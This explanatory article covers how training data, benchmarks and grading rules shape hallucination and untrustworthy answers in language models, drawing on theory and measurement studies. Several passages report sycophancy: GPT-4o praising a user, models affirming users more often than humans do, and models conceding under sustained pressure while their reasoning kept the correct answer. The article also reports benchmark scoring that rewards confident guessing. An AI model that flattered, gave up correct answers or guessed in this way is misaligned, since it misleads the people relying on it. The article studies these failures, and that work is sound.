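# How training data bears on hallucination, trustworthiness and harmful output in generative AI

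## The three risks, and how training data enters a model

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images and other media from very large collections of existing material, known as training data or corpora. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from the web. An image model learns from pictures paired with captions. A model's abilities depend heavily on its corpus, and so do some of its failures.

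People and organisations that use generative AI models are concerned about three kinds of failure. A model may state something false as fact, give an answer that should not be relied on for some other reason, or produce harmful material. These failures overlap, but training data contributes to each differently, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Hallucination, untrustworthy answers and harmful output

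A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hallucination, gives the example of a model that named Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona, and Urraca was his wife. A reader who does not already know the answer has little chance of noticing an error so close to the truth.

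That answer contradicts facts about the world, but a model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. When Zhang and colleagues uploaded several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which Japanese temple his mentor had returned to, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B named Eihei-ji, a temple that the paragraphs never mentioned. The answer misreported the document, whether or not the mentor really went there. A reader can catch this kind of error by rereading the document, but has to find another source to check an answer that a model gives from memory. Researchers therefore test whether models keep to a document separately from whether they answer correctly from memory. The company Vectara has ranked models since 2023 on how faithfully they keep to supplied documents, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes its newer method, in which a language model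 judges the answers with the help of errors that people have labelled.

An answer can be untrustworthy even if the model invents nothing. It may be wrong because the source was wrong or outdated, as when a model gives last year's tax threshold. It may be one-sided, such as describing a typical schoolteacher as a woman, or correct but unsourced, so that the reader cannot tell that it is correct. It may also only agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes a reply about litter in a park without bins, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o faulted the park and called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng (2026) found that on personal questions models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did.

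Harmful output is content that injures the people it depicts or reaches, or that helps someone injure others. A simple example is an ethnic slur given in response to a request for a joke. Harmful output can also be accurate. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous because they are accurate, so removing every error from a training corpus would not reduce this danger.

### From web page to model

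Developers assemble a corpus in stages, and each stage changes what a model can later learn. An imaginary hospital web page can illustrate these stages. The page was last revised in March 2021, gives the recommended dose of a drug, and cites a national guideline in a footnote.

The page first enters a web crawl. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes the best-known archive of this kind, and large developers also run their own crawlers. They supplement the crawl with licensed material, such as newspaper archives, and with collections of books, scientific papers and computer code. At this point the hospital's page still has its web address and the date the crawler fetched it. If the hospital changes the dose a week later, the saved copy will not change.

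Software then extracts the prose from each saved page and is meant to leave out the code, menus and advertisements. The extraction is imperfect. Tables lose their columns, and links and footnotes often disappear, so the extracted text may include the dose without the reference to the guideline.

Filtering comes next. Simple rules remove pages that are very short, very repetitive or in an unwanted language, and automatic classifiers score the rest for quality or harmful content. A quality classifier scores a page mainly on how it reads. It cannot look up the dose, so a fluent page with the wrong figure can score as well as one with the right figure.

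Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. If forty health sites have pasted in the hospital's text, perhaps one version remains, and it may not be the hospital's own or the most recent. The developer then mixes the sources by deciding how much of the training each collection will make up. Training may repeat a small set of textbooks several times and use only part of a large web crawl. Mixing lets the developer favour collections it trusts, but not individual statements within them.

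In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token of the mixed text from the tokens before it. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so training treats the hospital's dose the same way as a forum post that gives a different dose.

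Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, using written examples of good answers, comparisons of answers by people or other models, and rewards on tasks that a program can check. At this stage, the model learns what tone to use, which requests to refuse as dangerous and, to some extent, when to say "I don't know". It can also learn to flatter if the raters prefer answers that agree with them.

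Much is lost by the end, above all the link between a statement and its source. Many corpora keep the web address and the crawl date in a separate field, but developers usually train on the text alone. Training then spreads the effect of each page across parameters that countless other pages have also adjusted, so the model holds no list of documents. It may well reproduce the hospital's dose correctly, but it cannot look up where the dose came from, how old it is or whether the hospital has withdrawn it. When a user asks for a reference, a model working without retrieved sources generates one the same way it generates any other text, by producing likely tokens. The result may be a real paper, or a plausible title and authors for a paper that doesn't exist.

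### Data quality and provenance

Data quality has several parts, and a corpus can do well on one and badly on another. A corpus is accurate if its statements are true, complete if it covers the facts, languages and viewpoints that users will ask about, and current if its statements still hold. Developers also want it to be free of harmful material and needless duplicates. The hospital's page was accurate in 2021 but may be out of date now. A corpus of only checked encyclopedia articles would be accurate but badly incomplete. Quality also depends on the purpose, so a corpus without hate speech is of little use for training a model to recognise it.

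Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, when, under what terms, and how anyone changed it afterwards. For the hospital's page, a full record would include its web address, the hospital's name, the revision and crawl dates, the copyright terms, and the processing steps, including the one that dropped the footnote. A full record doesn't make a statement true, but it lets people check the statement and, if the source proves unreliable, find everything else that came from it. This matters at the scale of pre-training. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers gather these corpora automatically, and that much of what they gather is made up, out of date or biased.

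### How often current models hallucinate

There is no single figure for how often models hallucinate, because tests count different things. One widely used test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. It began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions test what a model can recall. The model gains a point for a correct answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. The firm chose this scoring because most tests do not penalise wrong answers, which encourages models to guess.

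The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has three main measures:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its Max setting, leads on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answers wrongly, 12 in 100. Fable fails to answer 21 questions in 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 that it answers wrongly, is about 57%. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, the exact rate could be anywhere from roughly 51% to 63%. Most of the answers Fable gives are still correct. Leaving partial answers aside, it answers about 91 questions in 100 and gets about 13% of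 those wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its Medium setting, has a hallucination rate of about 4%, the lowest of any model on the test. When it does not have the right answer, it nearly always declines or gives only a partial answer. However, it is not among the top three on net score. Third place is 64, so the formulas limit its accuracy to about 66% at most. It has either learned less than Fable or attempts fewer answers, but it makes far fewer false statements.

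The rankings differ because the hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model gets right. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and made up the last would have a hallucination rate of 100% and a net score of 98, while one that declined all 100 would have zero for both. This is also how LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, can have the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is probably the most useful figure for someone who will not check them, and Carbon gives at most about 4, compared with 12 for Fable.

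Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025 the best model scored only slightly above zero, and all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

### Longer answers, web search and the newest models

People often ask a chatbot for an explanation and then ask a follow-up question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for hallucination in such conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. A second language model fills the role of the user and generates two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then fetches the sources, in full where possible,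 and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail, a different measure from the one Artificial Analysis reports. For coding, it is the share of responses that rely on a nonexistent package or function. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

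| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and reduced it less for GPT-5.2, though the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on coding. Search reduced faulty references much more than unsupported content. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The typical remaining error is a real paper cited for something it does not contain. This is partly because the models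 could not open PDF files from the links they found. Fan and colleagues suspect that training data also contributes, because paper titles recur all over the web while the details usually appear only in the full text.

A separate set of short questions showed a related pattern. Models declined to answer more often when the question was about an artwork or paper that did not exist than when it was about a real but obscure one, perhaps because the corpus contains just enough about an obscure work for a model to guess. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also appeared again later in the same conversation.

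These rates should be read with some caution. Two postgraduate students also checked about 120 of the claims. The judging program's decisions about content matched theirs 87.9% of the time, while the students matched each other 92.5% of the time. The questions were designed to be hard, and developers have since replaced the models.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counted a finding as expired if the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. By that standard, 44% had expired, and another 34% had weakened. The expired findings include Walters and Wilder's 2023 result that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other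 models still do. Hallucination in specialised fields has weakened but not disappeared.

The older errors remain in circulation, both in court filings for which judges have sanctioned lawyers and in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Those papers are now among the material developers use to build new corpora.

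Sycophancy has a more mixed record. Of 11 findings about sycophancy and deception, Queen and Zou class six as expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. However, the tendency to give praise that follows the user's preference has grown stronger. The improvement under challenge may also be partly due to short tests. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns, and all seven models tested gave way more often as the conversation lengthened. Where Huang could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position even though the reply conceded the point. In those cases the model already had the fact, so a more accurate or more complete pre-training corpus would not have supplied anything it lacked.

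## Why error-free data still leads to false statements

Even if a developer could remove every false statement from a corpus, a base model trained on the rest would still state falsehoods. The rate would depend on how many facts the corpus leaves out.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first version of this result. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". A revision for the journal *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment on grading. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

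### Facts that follow no pattern

The argument concerns what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. A model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but no rule reveals whether a particular woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good prediction after the word "tuna", and a useful suggestion for a phone keyboard. But if a model writes whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next word well, and users then rely on the same model to write true sentences.

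Training a model to predict text can reward it for guessing a birthday it doesn't know. Suppose that a corpus does not contain Adam Kalai's birthday and the model has to continue "Adam Kalai was born on". If it gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability, its penalty for the date that comes next is −log(1/365), or about 5.9. If it puts 99% of the probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest equally over the dates, the penalty rises to about 10.5. People who write "was born on" nearly always go on to give a date, so a model that predicts well gives one too. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for this birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

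### The Is-It-Valid test

Kalai and colleagues generalise the argument by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. For the second task they define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each statement valid or erroneous. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors. The other half are plausible errors, each equally likely to be chosen.

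Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The researchers label a text valid if its probability is above a threshold and erroneous if it is not. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors, which is the probability each error would have if a model produced only errors and spread them evenly. The result is a lower limit on how often the model generates errors:

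err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err = the probability that a text the model generates is an error
- err_iiv = the share of statements in the Is-It-Valid test that the model labels wrongly
- |V|/|E| = the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors
- δ (delta) = a measure of miscalibration. It compares how much of the model's output and how much of real text lie above the threshold, and takes the difference.

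The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. One is accepting an error. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates each accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The classifier may also reject a valid text because the model gave it a low probability. If δ is small, texts below the threshold are about as common in the model's output as in real text. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up only a small share of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

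If "I don't know" is left out for now, a missing birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information about the date gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower limit on the error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

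### Why miscalibration is small after pre-training

The formula would be of little use if δ were large. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60% of real text but 70% of the model's output. Lowering their probabilities slightly and raising the others would then reduce the average penalty that pre-training minimises. Once training reaches a minimum, no such improvement is possible, so the two shares must nearly match. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the penalty as one rescales these probabilities. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is a modest assumption for a large neural network.

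This form of calibration is also weak. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning meets it, though the forecast is useless for telling which days will be wet. Some direct evidence comes from OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (post-training that uses rewards) and less well calibrated afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind their theorem uses.

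In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, slides for a talk at Stanford, Haupt (2025) accepted that δ and |V|/|E| are small but was less sure that the classification is hard. This matters because a model that can tell valid from invalid texts, as models can with spelling, has an err_iiv near zero, and the formula then sets no lower limit on errors. For arbitrary facts, however, Kalai and colleagues prove that the classification is hard.

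### What the facts seen once reveal

In the paper's model of arbitrary facts, every question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Each training example contains either that answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*.

This figure estimates how much is missing from the corpus, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that appeared only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday it gives only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday it does not give. The unavoidable errors come from these missing birthdays, not from the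 birthdays given once, which the model may reproduce correctly.

With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training cannot depend on answers that the corpus does not contain, so the proof treats those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. The classifier then errs half the time, on average, on the missing questions, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

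The supplement also describes a simple calibrated learner that comes close to this limit. It memorises every answer in the corpus. For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" at the rate found in real text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. The table shows both limits for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates per person.

| Birthday examples | Allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Lower limit on the error rate, before subtracting δ | Upper limit for the simple learner |
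|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (below zero) | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The lower limit rises from 0.08 to 0.19 because the theorem's allowance for chance shrinks as the corpus grows, not because a larger corpus causes more hallucination. The singleton rate is the same in every row, and so is the expected error rate, about 0.2. In a small sample, the singleton rate can differ noticeably from the true share of missing facts, and the model's random guesses can be right unusually often. With a billion examples, these effects hardly matter. The term 2/364, about 0.005, is small in every row.

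The rate of 0.2 is only an illustration. It would fall if the extra text kept mentioning the same people, but Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often they appear in the corpus. The error rate should be higher than the theorem gives for users who ask mainly about obscure people, and lower for those who ask about celebrities.

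For capital cities the singleton rate is practically zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references either, because authors, journals and indexes all repeat a paper's title. Yet models were constantly inventing references when they wrote. They suggested that a model with limited capacity might fail to store every title. The repetition of earlier tests described above found that the newest models rarely invent references, which fits the view that the problem was not fundamental.

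Adding statements of ignorance to the corpus would not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model learns to output "I don't know" about as often as people write it in similar text, which is much less often than the model lacks the fact.

### Errors from a poor fit

A corpus that contains everything a model needs can also lead to errors if the model cannot represent the pattern. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate on the pair is at least one half, and more examples would not lower it.

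Newer models have had similar trouble counting letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" across ten attempts. Models receive words as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the method of answering made the difference.

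### Testing the singleton result

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. To vary the share of facts seen once, they copied each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution so that a few records received many copies and most received few. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could produce anything from a corpus of mostly repeated facts to one in which nearly every fact appeared once.

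The hallucination rate, here the share of generated records that were false, rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration, which is subtracted in the theorem, also rose.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to some of the records, while leaving the singleton rate unchanged. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The benefit disappeared when they gave every record the same extra weight, because this restored the original relative frequencies.

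The experiment was repeated with four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, which were trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. With a singleton rate of about 28%, the smaller T5 was trained normally for two-thirds of the run, and then 5% of the biographies were repeated ten times each. Hallucination in freely written biographies fell by roughly 40%, and miscalibration rose and stayed high. The model's accuracy at completing a particular fact stopped improving, whereas it continued to improve slowly without the repetition.

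In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating biographies at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to what a developer could achieve today. The method also makes a model state the repeated facts more often, which lowers the share of false statements without teaching it anything about the missing facts. Miao and Kearns warn that this could bias what a model writes about.

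Their results support the relationship the theorem predicts, in small models and with very regular facts. They also give a reason to be cautious about removing every duplicate from a corpus. The reviewers listed on the paper have initials and affiliations that match those of Kalai and Vempala, so its publication is not good evidence that the theory was independently scrutinized.

### Why guessing survives post-training

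Post-training has reduced hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would have reduced it further if developers did not judge their models mainly by accuracy. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

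Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. In the runs by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. The tests included SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer may receive 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors or hallucinations receives 5 or 6. A model could therefore still score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting it didn't know.

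The 2025 preprint suggests penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, where *t* is a probability. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 60% chance, its expected score would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. Artificial Analysis's net score, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

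The *Nature* version calls a question with its scoring rule attached an "open rubric". Stating the rule helps because no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for the load a lift can carry may be dangerous. A good model should be able to guess when asked to and hold back when errors would be serious.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea with a simple way of reducing hallucination. A model answers a question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows how this consistency check changed the scores of four models on SimpleQA.

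| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the check | Score with a stated one-point penalty | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty, the check raised all four scores. It also raised them when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, taking GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.28. Much of the incentive to use the check therefore comes from the penalty itself. Telling the models about the penalty did make them more careful, and GPT-5 without the check then scored 0.18 instead of 0.05.

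The technique also scored better under open rubrics when wrong answers carried no penalty, but in that test it was modified so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. This result is therefore weaker evidence for rewarding caution. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

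The experiment shows which methods a grading rule would favour, but not whether developers would adopt the rule or how much hallucination would fall if they trained models under it.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorems in the 2023 paper apply to calibrated models, although its title suggests that hallucination is unavoidable. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated because real text contains much else. Its miscalibration, δ, is large enough to cancel the lower limit on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines everything else. In a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. In practice, it is difficult to do this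 without making the model decline many questions it could have answered.

Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked which models must hallucinate in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where true statements are rare and nothing distinguishes unseen true statements from unseen false ones. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data. If at most *K* statements are true and |U| are unseen, any unseen statement that the model might generate has at least a 1 − *K*/|U| chance of being false. This chance is close to 1, so a model can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it never states anything new.

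This result is compatible with the database example, since that program gives only stored answers, abstentions and calculations. The result applies to arbitrary facts, whereas a model can correctly state a sum it has never seen. Hallucination also depends on how often a model says something new, so a model that rarely does so will rarely hallucinate. Das and Srivastava tested the link only on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Their judges decided whether each output could be a review, not whether its claims were true.

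Another group of proofs, from the theory of what computers can calculate, shows that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and Tian, 2025) proves that the probability of meeting such an input can still be very small, given enough good training data. For arbitrary facts, enough data would mean a corpus that contains nearly every fact users ask about, which is conceivable for capital cities but not for everyone's birthday.

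In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) directly dispute the OpenAI argument. They hold that hallucination follows from the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words and cannot detect that it lacks a fact or withhold an answer, so better grading can change the model's style but not remove the cause of hallucination. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. In their own earlier experiments, this prevented all false answers.

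Part of this criticism is hard to reconcile with the evidence. A model can write "I don't know" as easily as any other sentence, and GPT-5-mini did so selectively enough to make far fewer errors than o4-mini while losing only a few points of accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess on every question, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above that of o4-mini, so most of the answers it had withheld were wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case when they doubt that incentives alone will eliminate hallucination. They also trace the problem to regions where training data is sparse, which is close to the singleton argument that their rebuttal barely addresses.

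*Paper close reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises objections to the argument about grading, though it covers only the preprint's abstract and introduction. It asks why the leading models hallucinate less as their scores rise if developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they did not know Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek's model still invented dates, but stopped when the post's author explicitly told it that it could say it didn't know.

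The *Nature* version acknowledges that hallucination has decreased substantially, and presents accuracy scores as an obstacle to further progress. This claim is easier to defend than the preprint's statement that models are always in "test-taking" mode. The survey of ten tests shows what they rewarded in 2025, but not how strongly developers trained their models to do well on them.

Another problem, according to the LessWrong post, is that the people and programs that grade answers during post-training make mistakes. If a grader accepts a plausible falsehood, training reinforces it, even when the model could have given the right answer. Kalai and colleagues mention that automatic graders sometimes accept wrong answers, but in their main argument they assume that the grader knows what is correct. Penalties would not help with wrong answers that the grader fails to recognise.

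The theorems also assume that the corpus contains no errors. Real corpora contain many, and a base model can copy them, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than their lower limits. The assumption lets them show that clean data is not enough to prevent hallucination, but it also means that developers cannot use the formulas to estimate how much hallucination would fall if they removed the errors from a real corpus.

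## How often a fact appears in the data and whether the model gets it right

The singleton-rate theorem concerns facts that are missing from the corpus. A model may also fail to learn a fact that is in its corpus. Many of the facts people ask about appear in only a few of the corpus's documents. In corpora that researchers can search, a model is more likely to answer correctly when more documents contain the fact.

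### Counting the relevant documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reported an early large count of how often facts appear in training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough. Of the 300 matching documents they read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

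BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. On a second set of questions, people who were given the background text did best on the facts with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare facts were not simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the difference by training a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The removed documents made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already gotten most of those wrong.

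*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) checked the documents more carefully, using nanochat, a family of small models pre-trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. For each of about 14,000 questions, the researchers retrieved the 100 best-matching pages from a 97-million-page version of the collection and kept those that contained the answer. A language model then read the text around each answer and removed pages that matched only by coincidence, such as a page about a song called "Paris" for a question about the city's bakeries. At least one page remained for 66% of the questions taken from Google searches and 71% of those based on Wikipedia.

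They sorted these questions into four groups by number of confirmed pages (1–5, 6–20, 21–50 and more than 50). In the models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy from memory more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, answered almost nothing correctly at any frequency, probably because it had too little capacity to store the facts. When the search confirmed no pages, a 1.9-billion-parameter model was right only about 1% of the time.

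The way training adjusts a model's parameters partly explains why it is more likely to get rare facts wrong. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that a rare fact produces few adjustments, and that later adjustments from more common material can overwrite them.

### Facts that appear only once

The same fact can appear in many wordings in ordinary text, so it is hard to count exactly how often it occurs in a model's training data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models on a database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, the relation "has track" and a track title. Each fact appeared once in every pass through the data. The researchers gave a model the subject and relation, and counted a hallucination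 if the object it produced did not match the data. Because the data contained the right answers and no wrong ones, any error on these facts was a failure to memorise.

The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had trained on, even after the longest training on just 1% of the database (more than six million facts). To reach 5%, a model had to be about ten times as large as the usual rule recommended for that amount of data, so it needed about ten times the computing power.

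The usual rule comes from ordinary text, where grammar, stock phrases and repeated facts let a model predict a great deal without memorising it. A model can predict almost nothing about one album's tracks from another's, so it has to memorise each list separately. With more facts to memorise, a model of the same size hallucinated at a higher rate. Getting that rate close to the minimum for a given model took 20 or more passes through the data, whereas developers normally made only one or a few.

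The extra passes eventually made the models worse on facts outside the training data. Always choosing the most probable answer reduced errors on the training facts to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag each model's false answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the detectors were worse at finding those errors without raising false alarms. Some of this decline follows from the lower error rate itself, although the researchers treat their measure of detection as independent of it. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. Its warnings are correct 94% of the time if half of all answers are wrong, but only 46% of the time if 5% are wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a larger model's errors look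 more like its correct answers, though they may. Either way, someone who relies on the warnings will have to check more false alarms per real error with a larger model.

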